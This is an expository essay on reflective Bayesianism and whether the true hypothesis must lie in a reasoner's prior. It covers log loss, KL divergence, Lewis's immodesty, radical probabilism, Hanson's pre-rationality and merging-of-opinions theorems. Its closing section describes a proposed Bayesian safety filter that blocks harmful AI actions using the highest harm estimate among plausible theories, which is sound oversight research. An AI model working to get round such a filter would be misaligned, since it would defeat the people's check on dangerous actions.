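# Reflective Bayesianism and whether the true world must be among one's hypotheses

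## Priors, hypotheses and what it means for the truth to be among them

Bayesianism is a theory of rational belief in which beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability, and a reasoner who learns something new revises them using Bayes' theorem. Statisticians use it to analyse data, and philosophers and theorists of artificial agents use it as a model of an ideal learner.

In all these uses the reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world produces observations and distributes probability over them. Evidence shifts probability among these hypotheses but adds no new ones. Most theorems showing that this procedure ends at the truth therefore assume that the truth was among the hypotheses from the start. In 2021 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, gave the name "reflective Bayesian" to someone who reasons this way and also believes whatever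 is needed to justify doing so. One candidate for the justifying belief, in the words of Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism*, is that "the best prior is already one of my hypotheses". Whether anyone should believe that depends largely on what it means, which the example of a coin can make exact.

### A coin and three hypotheses

Suppose an observer records repeated coin flips as heads or tails. A hypothesis, in the strict sense, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible finite sequence of observations. For observations coded as 0 and 1, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) requires that the empty sequence have probability 1 and that the probability of any finite sequence equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-step continuations. The simplest hypotheses describe a coin with a fixed bias. If the chance of heads is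 θ on every flip, a particular sequence of t flips with k heads has probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(t − k). Other hypotheses let the chance of heads depend on earlier flips. The extreme case is a deterministic hypothesis, such as "heads, tails, heads, tails, forever", which puts probability 1 on a single infinite sequence.

An observer's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the observer gives weight. Suppose the observer has three hypotheses about the probability that the coin lands heads: 1/4 (Low), 1/2 (Fair) and 3/4 (High). The observer has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a weight of 1/3. These weights are the prior.

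We can read the 3/4 inside High as a chance, a physical tendency of the coin, but the 1/3 assigned to High has to be a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) argues for this on the grounds that a hypothesis is not a repeatable event, so it has no tendency to come about.

Now the coin lands heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to what the observer saw, which makes 1/4 for Low, 1/2 for Fair and 3/4 for High. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior:

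P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the likelihood, and P(h | e) is the posterior, the reasoner's probability for h after taking e into account. The denominator P(e) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. For the first head, P(e) is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4) = 1/2. High therefore rises to (3/4 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/2, Fair stays at 1/3, and Low drops to 1/6. These posteriors become the prior for the second flip.

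To forecast that flip, the observer averages the three hypotheses' probabilities of heads, using their current weights: 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/12, or about 0.583. This weighted average is called the mixture. If the next three flips come up heads, tails, heads, the numbers change as follows.

| Flips so far | Weight on Low | Weight on Fair | Weight on High | Mixture's probability of heads next |
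|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| HH | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| HHT | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.575 |
| HHTH | 0.065 | 0.348 | 0.587 | 0.630 |

The mixture also assigns a probability to every sequence, so formally it is a hypothesis too, though not one of the three. It does not describe a coin with a fixed bias. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each of the first two flips, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of 7/24 (about 0.29) rather than 1/4, because a first head shifts weight towards High and makes a second head more likely. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) explains that, for any model that learns from data, a joint forecast of several observations usually differs from the product of the separate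 forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts

To call one hypothesis better than another, a reasoner needs a way of scoring them. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome probability 1 has a loss of zero. One who gave it 1/2 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one who gave it probability zero has an infinite loss.

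Log loss adds up flip by flip, and the total equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. On heads, heads, tails, heads, the mixture loses 0.69, 0.54, 1.03 and 0.55 nats, for a total of 2.82. High loses 2.25 in total, Fair 2.77 and Low 4.45.

One reason to use the measure is that it is *proper*, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Another is that it is *local*, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, not on how the forecast divided the rest. Vehtari and Ojanen, who use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it a score, note that it is the only measure with both properties, apart from changes of scale and starting point.

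Log loss on four flips is partly luck. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, removes the luck by averaging over what the true distribution would produce. If p is the true distribution and q the forecast, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. In words, it is the average extra log loss from forecasting with q when p is true. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take a coin that really lands heads 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew this would still lose 0.673 nats per flip on average, since the coin is random. Fair would lose 0.693, so its divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats per flip. For High the figure is 0.054 and for Low 0.274.

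### Realizability and its failure

Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the space and has positive prior weight. If the coin's real bias is 3/4, realizability holds for the observer with Low, Fair and High. Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term this way in *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents. They add that game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth".

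Statisticians mostly speak of specification instead. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model (a family of distributions with a parameter θ) correctly specified if some value of θ gives the distribution that the data follow, and misspecified otherwise. The two vocabularies differ slightly. An observer who spreads a smooth prior over every bias from 0 to 1 gives each exact bias probability zero, so "positive prior weight" cannot apply literally. Instead, the true bias must lie in the family and every interval around it must have positive weight.

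If the coin's bias is 0.6, the observer's three hypotheses are all misspecified, but Fair comes closest to the truth. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* introduces weak realizability, the assumption that one hypothesis in the space is best, even if none is true. Demski gives no formula for "best", but for forecasts the natural reading is the smallest KL divergence from the truth. On that reading, Fair is the best hypothesis, so the observer's space is weakly realizable.

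Even the weaker assumption can fail. In Demski's example, a reasoner watching a fair coin has two hypotheses, one that gives heads probability 1/3 and one that gives it probability 2/3. Both have a divergence of 0.059 nats per flip, so neither is the best hypothesis. Vehtari and Ojanen make a related distinction in statistical theory between the case where a single parameter value minimizes the divergence and the case where a set of values does.

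In the two-coin example, someone who ignored the evidence and weighted the two hypotheses equally at every flip would forecast 1/2 each time, matching the fair coin perfectly. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) calls this "convex recovery", meaning that no single member of the family matches the truth but some fixed average of members does. The Bayesian mixture is not that fixed average, because its weights change with each flip.

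Statisticians also have labels for the situation analysts believe they are in. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced these labels in 1994, using M for the list of models. As Yao (2019) summarizes them in *Bayesian Aggregation*, a problem is M-closed if one of the models on the list expresses the true process, although the analyst does not know which. It is M-complete if the true model exists but is not on the list, and the analyst has a fuller model of their own beliefs but uses the list because it is easier to compute with or explain. It is M-open if the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write down an explicit substitute for it, because they lack the time or expertise or because the task is too hard.

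M-closed means the same as realizability. Usage of M-open is less settled. Jewson applies it to any case where someone updates by Bayes' rule with a model known to be wrong. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, use it only for data whose source has no true model. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare as a sequence of letters. Shakespeare was the source, but in their view it makes no sense to model the mechanism that produced the sequence. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) uses a similarly strict sense, in which M-open data come from outside the class of random processes. "Misspecification" is the safer word when one means only that no hypothesis in the space is true.

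### The actual sequence and the law behind it

"The actual world is in my prior" can mean either that the actual sequence of observations is among the outcomes the reasoner considers possible, or that the law generating the sequence is among the reasoner's hypotheses. These two meanings are easy to confuse. Sterkenburg and de Heide distinguish them in their notation by separating the outcome space, which contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, from the hypothesis space.

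Demski's two coins show how far apart the meanings are. With a weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis, the mixture gives any particular sequence of n flips with k heads the probability

(2^k + 2^(n − k)) / (2 × 3^n)

which is positive whatever n and k are. No finite record of flips can be one that the reasoner had ruled out. For a sequence of ten flips with five heads the formula gives about 0.00054. A fair coin gives the same sequence 1/1024, or about 0.00098. So the reasoner thought the sequence possible, if a little over half as likely as it really was.

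That prior gives the fair-coin law zero weight, and because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplication, the weight stays at zero after any number of flips. The mixture's predictions also differ from a fair coin's. They agree on the first flip, but the mixture gives two heads in a row a probability of 5/18, while the fair coin gives 1/4. Realizability concerns the law, so a reasoner can satisfy the first meaning completely while failing the second. Satisfying the second guarantees the first, because if the true law has positive weight, the mixture gives positive probability to every finite sequence that the law can produce.

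A further question is how real "the law" is. One could always take the truth to be the deterministic hypothesis that puts probability 1 on the sequence that actually occurs, but then even the observer with Low, Fair and High would be misspecified about a coin of bias 3/4. Vehtari and Ojanen treat the true model as a theoretical device for studying how well a method based on a reasoner's beliefs would perform, and they advise against positing one in order to build practical methods. The idea of a law is harder to apply to Shakespeare. His text is plainly one of the possible sequences of letters, but talk of its law may be meaningless.

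### A reasoner smaller than its world

In a computer simulation, the programmer can make realizability true by generating the data from one of the models on the list. Vehtari and Ojanen give this as an example of the M-closed view holding literally, and say such cases are rare. For most working statisticians, the doubt about realizability is practical, because the processes they study are complicated and their lists of models are short.

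Demski and Garrabrant open the MIRI essay with a doubt of a different kind. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of that environment in its head, or, if unsure which environment it was in, could hold every possible one and weigh them as a Bayesian does. An agent that is part of its environment cannot do so in any straightforward way. A model of the world in full detail would have to include the agent in full detail, and the part of the agent that does the modelling would then have to be as big as the whole. More memory does not obviously help, because the added memory is also part of the world. (Self-reference makes further trouble when the agent's predictions affect what it predicts.)

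A small reasoner might still possess the right theory in one sense. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe, which may take few words to write down, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. To apply Bayes' rule, however, the agent needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is a definite probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. If it can't calculate this probability for the true theory, it doesn't know how much to change its confidence in the theory after an observation.

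## Using Bayes' rule and having reasons to endorse it

Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes simple belief in a doctrine, which means reasoning as the doctrine prescribes, from reflective belief, which means holding the further beliefs that would justify reasoning that way. A reasoner can follow Bayes' rule without ever asking whether it is a good rule. It is also possible for a philosopher to think it is the right rule but lack the computing power to follow it.

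The distinction comes from logic. Mathematicians can derive most of their theorems from the axioms of set theory. Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent (no contradiction follows from its axioms), it cannot prove that it is. People who use set theory still believe it is consistent, and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this, so their confidence comes from something outside set theory. Demski argues that this is more awkward for a theory of rationality, because such a theory is meant to describe all correct thinking. A philosopher who took set theory to be the foundation of rational thought would have to defend its consistency with tools from outside it, which are irrational by the philosopher's own standard.

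A person can even have simple belief in one doctrine and reflective belief in another. Demski borrows a joke from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the rules require us to be consequentialists, good people are deontologists, and virtue ethics is what works. If that were true, a consequentialist, who judges everything by its results, would endorse virtue ethics, because cultivating virtues would produce better results than calculating them. Similarly, someone who applies Bayes' rule flawlessly might on reflection prefer to reason differently.

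Demski gives no formal definition of reflective belief. A definition could require only that a justifying argument exists, or also that the reasoner has recognized it. In the comments under the essay, Demski suggests something in between, that the reasoner would accept the argument if someone presented it.

### Five beliefs that would justify a Bayesian

Demski's simple Bayesian has coherent credences (degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability) and updates them by Bayes' rule, which are the two core norms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. There is no single set of beliefs that would justify doing so, and *Reflective Bayesianism* considers five candidates:

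- My prior is the best one. No other distribution has more information about the world unless it draws on observations.
- I can't gain information except by observing things.
- The truth is among my hypotheses (realizability).
- One of my hypotheses is the best, even if none is true (weak realizability).
- I am calibrated or can easily become so, meaning that about 80 percent of the things I call 80 percent likely happen.

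These beliefs differ in how much they rule out. Someone who thinks no prior is better than their own has no reason to change it except in response to an observation. Someone who believes only that information comes from observation can accept that a better-informed friend has better probabilities, but denies that thinking harder would bring their own closer to the friend's.

Realizability is compatible with learning something by thinking, but Demski expects the gains to be limited, since a reasoner able to compute with the true hypothesis already has enough power to simulate the whole world. Realizability does guarantee that a reasoner who becomes confident enough of the true hypothesis will make optimal decisions from then on. Weak realizability follows from realizability and is easier to believe, and Demski thinks it preserves most of the theoretical consequences. Calibration justifies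 much less. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is calibrated on a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails, but misses the pattern.

Demski argues that people relied on these beliefs implicitly, not that they held them explicitly, although Demski once heard an unusually self-critical Bayesian state the first one. An author proves a result using realizability or calibration, a popular summary says that it holds "under some technical assumptions", and readers remember the result but forget the assumptions. Demski thinks this happens all the time, and that sometimes even the original authors forget.

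### Why every forecaster's own numbers look best

To believe literally that one's own prior is best is to treat the prior as a fact about the world. Demski calls this "multiverse frequentism", the idea that a prior gives the actual frequency of different possible universes. For the observer who put a weight of 1/3 on each of the coins Low, Fair and High, it would mean that the coin lands heads three quarters of the time in exactly a third of the possible universes. Demski thinks this confuses the map with the territory. A similar idea may still explain the appeal of priors designed to be objective, such as Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

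There is a better argument for the same belief, and it uses only the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a credence of 0.7 and will be scored by squared error. A forecast of x then loses (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry, so the forecaster's expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

Under squared error, a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 from forecasting 0.7 and 0.22 from forecasting 0.6. Every forecast other than 0.7 raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from 0.7. Squared error is therefore proper, like log loss. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by forecasting 0.7 and only 0.30 by forecasting 1, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

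The point extends from single forecasts to whole priors. Under log loss, a reasoner expects to lose by switching to someone else's prior, because that prior's KL divergence from the reasoner's own can't be negative. Over two flips, for example, the observer with three coins expects the mixture to beat Fair by 0.014 nats, even though they give Fair a one-in-three chance of being exactly right.

The philosopher David Lewis named this property immodesty in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). A method for turning evidence into degrees of belief is immodest if someone using it to estimate the accuracy of all such methods would not estimate any other to be more accurate. Lewis compared a method without this property to a consumer magazine that rates consumer magazines and recommends a competitor. A reader who trusted the magazine would have to take its advice and stop trusting it. Lewis concluded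 that only an immodest method can keep a person's trust.

Lewis did not think that immodesty was enough, and his counterexample was a fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable. Proper scoring rules make the problem general. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 for herself and 0.46 for a colleague whose credence is 0.2. The colleague expects a loss of 0.16 for himself and 0.41 for her, so each expects to be the more accurate forecaster. Since every coherent set of credences passes this test, passing it doesn't show which credences are closer to the truth.

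Lewis met the opposite difficulty when he applied the test to Rudolf Carnap's family of methods. Each method adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones and forecasts the resulting frequency. With two kinds and λ = 2, a person who has seen one head gives the next flip a probability of 2/3 of landing heads. With λ = 0, the person becomes certain of heads after a single flip. Using Carnap's measure of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, and that it is the reckless one with λ = 0 when the sample is empty or all of one kind. He kept the requirement of immodesty and concluded that the measure was at fault.

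Later philosophers built a research programme on that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), an accuracy-based argument starts with conditions on how to score beliefs and a rule of rational choice, such as maximizing expected value. It then uses a mathematical theorem to derive a norm for belief from the two. One common condition is strict propriety, which Pérez Carballo's *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* states as the demand that anyone with coherent credences should expect them to score better than any alternative.

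Philosophers have used such arguments to defend Bayes' rule. Before the first flip, the observer with three coins can compare plans for what to forecast after seeing heads. Bayes' rule gives 7/12. Conditional on heads, the observer expects this forecast to have a squared error of 0.243 on the second flip, compared with 0.250 for keeping the forecast at 1/2. The calculation is the same as for rain, with 7/12 in place of 0.7. Someone with this prior should therefore plan to update by Bayes' rule, provided that the only plans considered are ways of responding to observations.

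Philosophers disagree about how much of this follows from Lewis's magazine example. Blackwell and Drucker (*When Propriety Is Improper*, 2017) accept that people should not hold credences that look worse, by their own standards of accuracy, than an available alternative. But someone with a credence of 0.7 who scores by absolute error will expect a credence of 1 to score better, and they could fix this mismatch by changing the standard instead of the credence.

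The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2009 that every acceptable measure is proper. He reasoned that any coherent credences could be the right ones for somebody, because a person could learn that they match the objective chances. An acceptable measure should then never make such credences look bad to the person who holds them. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could not be right for anybody on these grounds. For example, a person might be certain that an event has a chance of 1 and also certain that it will not happen. The probability laws allow this combination, but no discovery about chances could make it reasonable.

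For a reasoner deciding whether to trust a prior, this dispute matters less than it may seem. Even if squared error is the right measure and the expected-loss calculation therefore holds, it establishes a narrower claim than "my prior is best".

### Forecasts known only by description

In the calculation about rain, the rival's forecast x was a fixed number. Suppose instead that the observer with three coins meets a mint worker who knows whether the coin is Low, Fair or High, and so will forecast 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The observer forecasts 1/2 and expects a squared error of 0.250 on the first flip, but expects the worker's squared error to be 0.208.

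The worker's number tends to be high when heads is likely and low when it is not. The proof that one's own forecast is best still holds, but it assumes that a rival's number does not vary with the truth in this way. If the worker says "3/4", the observer will adopt that number at once. Until then, the observer can identify the better forecast only as whatever the worker would say. Demski uses this to reply to people who think that a Bayesian must regard their own prior as best, arguing that one can believe that someone else knows more without knowing exactly what they believe.

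The observer still needs to hear from the worker, which is an observation. A believer in the second of Demski's five propositions, that information comes only from observing, can accept everything so far. The case that troubles this empiricist is a computation. Demski's example is factoring. Take the question whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and a reasoner who has not worked it out and gives "yes" a credence of 0.7. A reliable factoring program would answer 1 if the number splits and 0 if it doesn't. Before running it, the reasoner does not know which answer will come out, but expects the program to lose nothing under squared error, against 0.21 for the credence of 0.7. Even a program that gave the wrong answer 5 percent of the time would have an expected loss of only 0.05. The reasoner should therefore prefer the program's output to the present credence, sight unseen.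 (The program finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97.)

A commenter on the essay objected that a factoring program is a flowchart ending in "yes" or "no", not a probability distribution. Demski conceded that the essay should have distinguished distributions from descriptions of distributions. The example still works, because the reasoner needs only a description of the distribution to decide to run the program and replace the old credence with its output.

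Lewis's argument now counts against the reasoner's own prior. In Blackwell and Drucker's reconstruction, it rules out a person's credences when the person can adopt an incompatible alternative with higher expected accuracy. The observer cannot adopt the mint worker's forecast just by thinking, but the reasoner can adopt the program's by using some computing time. A reasoner who trusts their present credences and wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to replace them.

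Moving from 0.7 to 1 in this way is a non-Bayesian update, a change of probabilities that does not come from applying Bayes' rule to an observation. The number 8,051 splits into two factors in every possible world, so the laws of probability already require a credence of 1, and a reasoner who obeyed them would have nothing to learn from the program. Starting at 0.7 breaks those laws, so a reasoner who does so is not strictly following the Bayesian doctrine. To condition on the program's output as ordinary evidence, the reasoner would need a prior that gave weight to outcomes in which the arithmetic comes out differently.

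Demski can justify the empiricist's belief only for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner, the ideal agent in the theory, is logically omniscient (it knows every logical consequence of what it believes), so further thought is useless to it. The belief is false of anyone who has been surprised by the result of a calculation.

### Radical probabilism

In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to develop a less restrictive doctrine, which he later called radical probabilism. It still requires a person's credences to cohere with one another, but it allows them to change even when the person has not become certain of any observation.

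Jeffrey's best-known example is a glimpse of a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks at first that the cloth has a 30 percent chance of being green, and after the glimpse thinks 70 percent. Bayes' rule needs a proposition that the shopkeeper has learned for certain, and there may be no such proposition that the shopkeeper could put into words. Jeffrey's rule takes the new credence in green as given and works out its consequences for everything else:

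New P(A) = P(A | E) × new P(E) + P(A | not E) × new P(not E)

Here E is "the cloth is green" and A is "it will sell tomorrow". If the shopkeeper thinks that green cloth sells with probability 0.4 and other cloth with probability 0.8, then raising P(E) from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers P(A) from 0.68 to 0.52. When the new P(E) is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

This rule is still rigid, meaning that the probability of a sale given that the cloth is green does not change. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that this is sometimes too strict, because learning that something is true can also change one's view of what makes it true. A detective's evidence that one of two suspects was at the scene might point more to one than the other. Yablo proposes a Jeffrey-style generalization of Bayes' rule that adjusts both the credence that a claim is true and the credences about what makes it true.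 Jeffrey did not treat his own rule as compulsory. He held that any move from one coherent set of credences to another is permissible in principle, whether it comes from a glimpse or from an hour of thought.

That only partly accommodates updates like the one after factoring, because a credence of 0.7 about 8,051 is still a mistake if coherence includes giving every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Demski says in the comments to *Reflective Bayesianism* that versions of the view that keep the usual probability axioms and drop only the demand for Bayesian updates fit most easily with logical omniscience. Demski prefers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and is puzzled that Jeffrey arrived at radical probabilism without being motivated by this problem.

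A commenter asked the more basic question of what is left of Bayesianism without its update rule. Probabilists often defend their norms with Dutch book arguments, which show that a person who violates a norm would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Such an argument is fair only if the bookmaker knows nothing that the bettor could not have known. The commenter argued that specifying what the bettor could have known requires the theory of good reasoning that the Dutch book was supposed to provide. Demski replied that the idea had been useful, since the criterion behind logical induction came from thinking about Dutch books and the method followed soon afterwards.

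*Radical Probabilism* can seem to permit believing anything. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* lists a related complaint among the main challenges to Jeffrey, that if probabilities are subjective, it seems inconsistent to call some probability judgments better than others. The essay argues that Jeffrey's view can meet this challenge. The factoring case suggests part of the answer, since the reasoner has a good reason to rank the program's answer above a guess. A change of credence without such a reason, such as one caused by a blow to the head, has nothing in its favour even if the new credences cohere.

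Economists have studied a more limited way of abandoning a prior. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) describes an agent who is slightly unsure of her own prior. She has beliefs about several priors and uses the one she considers most probable. When she becomes aware of an event she had never thought of, she revises her confidence in all of them and may switch to another.

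### Where a prior comes from

An agent who can doubt her prior can also ask how she came to have it. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had worked on this question. The commenter added that asking it might tempt a person to replace their prior with the average of all the priors they could have been born with, which would also be a non-Bayesian update.

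In the usual economic models every agent knows every agent's prior, so nobody can be uncertain about where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage at which the agent does not yet know which prior nature will assign. The agent's probabilities at that stage are the pre-prior. Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. If q is my pre-prior and p is the prior that I might receive, then

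q(E | nature gives me p, and gives other people theirs) = p(E)

for every event E. In words, I should treat the assignment of my prior as a piece of evidence, and my prior should be what I get by updating on it.

The condition is more demanding than it looks. Hanson imagines two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose one gives it a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and both attribute the difference to their priors. For the first astronomer to be pre-rational, an infinite universe must have a probability of 0.7 given the actual assignment of priors and 0.3 given that the two priors were swapped. The astronomer must therefore believe that the process that shaped their own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe. Worse, they must believe that their colleague's prior carries no information about the universe beyond what their own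 does.

No ordinary account of where people's attitudes come from supports this. If optimism is partly genetic, a child is no more likely to inherit the gene for it in worlds where optimism is justified, and the same laws of inheritance apply to all siblings. Hanson concludes that people who agree about such origins cannot both be pre-rational and have different priors.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected to pre-rationality with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads one third or two thirds of the time. Pre-rationality would require the robot to treat the programmer's flip as evidence about other coins, which it plainly was not. Demski discusses Hanson's paper at length in an earlier essay, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, and still shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that keeps using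 a prior it knows to be arbitrary, even though it violates no law of probability. Demski compares it to a robot whose memory has been hit by a cosmic ray, which ought to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of the damage.

Demski doubts the formal apparatus. No actual agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why a condition on pre-priors should persuade an actual agent. As Wei Dai complained, the condition also gives the robot no method for getting from its arbitrary prior to a better one. Hanson replied that he was only adding one requirement to a list, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point was too much to ask. When the subject came up again under *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski thought it might be possible to build a version of the model that made more sense, but had not yet done so.

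The obvious repair is to average people's priors. A test case in the comments to *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* sets each person's prior for some proposition by rolling a die and dividing by ten, so the priors range from 0.1 to 0.6 and average 0.35. The commenter who proposed the case saw no reason to exchange one meaningless number for another. Someone replied that averaging removes the variation between people without changing their average error. Under squared error it does help, because if everyone switched to 0.35, the average loss would fall by 0.029 whether the proposition was true or false. Yet a person who rolled a six and treats the resulting 0.6 as correct expects a loss of 0.24 from keeping it and about 0.30 from switching. Under a proper score, people always expect to do best by keeping their own prior, so only knowing about the die gives this person a reason to switch.

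## The case for assuming that the truth is among one's hypotheses

A prior chosen by rolling a die need not do lasting harm. Suppose the die sets the probability of a full hypothesis about what people will observe, and that hypothesis is true. Someone who rolled a one gives it a probability of 0.1, and someone who rolled a six gives it 0.6. If both update by Bayes' rule on the same evidence, the first person's total log loss will exceed that of a forecaster who knew the truth by at most about 2.3 nats, and the second's by at most about 0.5, however long they forecast. Much of the appeal of realizability comes from this guarantee, which takes only a few lines to prove.

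### What a positive weight guarantees

Let h be the true hypothesis, w its prior weight and x any sequence of observations. The mixture's probability for x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. One of those terms is w × h(x), and none of the others is negative, so

mixture(x) ≥ w × h(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

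loss of the mixture on x ≤ loss of h on x + ln(1/w)

With a weight of 0.01, the total extra loss is therefore at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over 10,000 flips, that is less than 0.0005 nats per flip. Even with a weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8 nats.

Bayes' rule also shows when the mixture pays this cost. Rearranging the formula for the posterior gives

loss of the mixture − loss of h = ln(posterior weight of h / prior weight of h)

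After heads, heads, tails, heads, the observer with three coins had raised High's weight from 0.333 to 0.587. The logarithm of the ratio of the new weight to the old is 0.57, which is the gap between the mixture's loss of 2.82 and High's loss of 2.25. The mixture's loss can exceed that of a hypothesis h only if h's weight has risen, and no weight can exceed 1, so the gap is limited.

When the true hypothesis is deterministic, the same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on ideal learning agents, considers a forecaster who always guesses the symbol that the mixture makes more likely. A wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, while the truth gave it 1, so each wrong guess at least doubles the weight of the truth. If that weight starts at 0.01, it can double only six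 times without exceeding 1, so the forecaster will make at most six wrong guesses in total.

When the truth involves chance, the mixture's expected extra loss on each flip is a KL divergence, which is never negative. These divergences sum to at most ln(1/w) over all future flips, so they must approach zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved something stronger in 1962. Let P be the true distribution and Q the reasoner's mixture. Their condition, called absolute continuity, is that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If it holds, then with P-probability 1

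max over A of | Q(A | first t observations) − P(A | first t observations) | → 0 as t grows

Strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound. The event A can concern the next flip or the entire infinite future. In that sense the reasoner's opinions merge with the truth. A positive prior weight w on the true law is enough to meet the condition, because then Q(A) ≥ w × P(A) for every A.

Leike illustrates the theorem with the old puzzle of how anyone can learn that all ravens are black after seeing only finitely many. If the true law produces only black ravens and has positive weight, the reasoner's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1. Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that it must have held from the start if the reasoner never rules out a finite sequence that could occur and the reasoner's opinions merge with the truth in this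 full sense.

### Agents learn only about what they do

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so the distribution P in the theorem describes what happens when the agent follows its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). Merging makes the agent right about the results of that policy, including how much reward it will bring, but not necessarily about actions it never takes.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers every day. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Under the true hypothesis, the right lever always gives 1. Under a rival hypothesis, pulling the right lever once ends all rewards forever. If the rival has a weight of 0.9, the agent expects an average of only 0.1 a day after pulling right, so it pulls left. Both hypotheses predict the 0.5 it receives, so the weights don't change. The agent has the truth among its hypotheses and never makes a wrong forecast, yet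 it forgoes half the available reward for as long as it runs.

Leike proves a general version. For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a prior that gives positive weight to every environment in a very broad class and still keeps the agent on that policy, as long as the reward it expects does not fall close to zero. Leike calls this a dogmatic prior. It limits the benefit of realizability described in Demski's essay, since a reasoner was sure to make optimal decisions only after becoming confident of the true hypothesis, and the agent with the levers never becomes confident of it.

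One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Such an agent would eventually try the right lever, which would end its income if the rival hypothesis were true. Leike proves that Thompson sampling approaches optimal performance in the long run, but the proof again assumes that the true environment is in the class.

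### A safety filter that needs the true theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rely on the same assumption in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which proposes a way to block dangerous actions by AI systems. They imagine a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows who. Suppose nine of ten equally credible members put the chance that an action will cause harm at 1 percent, and the tenth puts it at 50 percent. The average is 5.9 percent, which badly understates the danger if the tenth member is right, whereas the highest estimate is safe to use whoever is right.

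With a large set of theories, the one that assigns the highest probability to harm may be absurd, so the filter has to ignore theories with too little posterior weight without discarding the true one. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. With probability at least 95 percent, a filter that keeps every theory with at least that much weight will always keep the true one, and the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps will then be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

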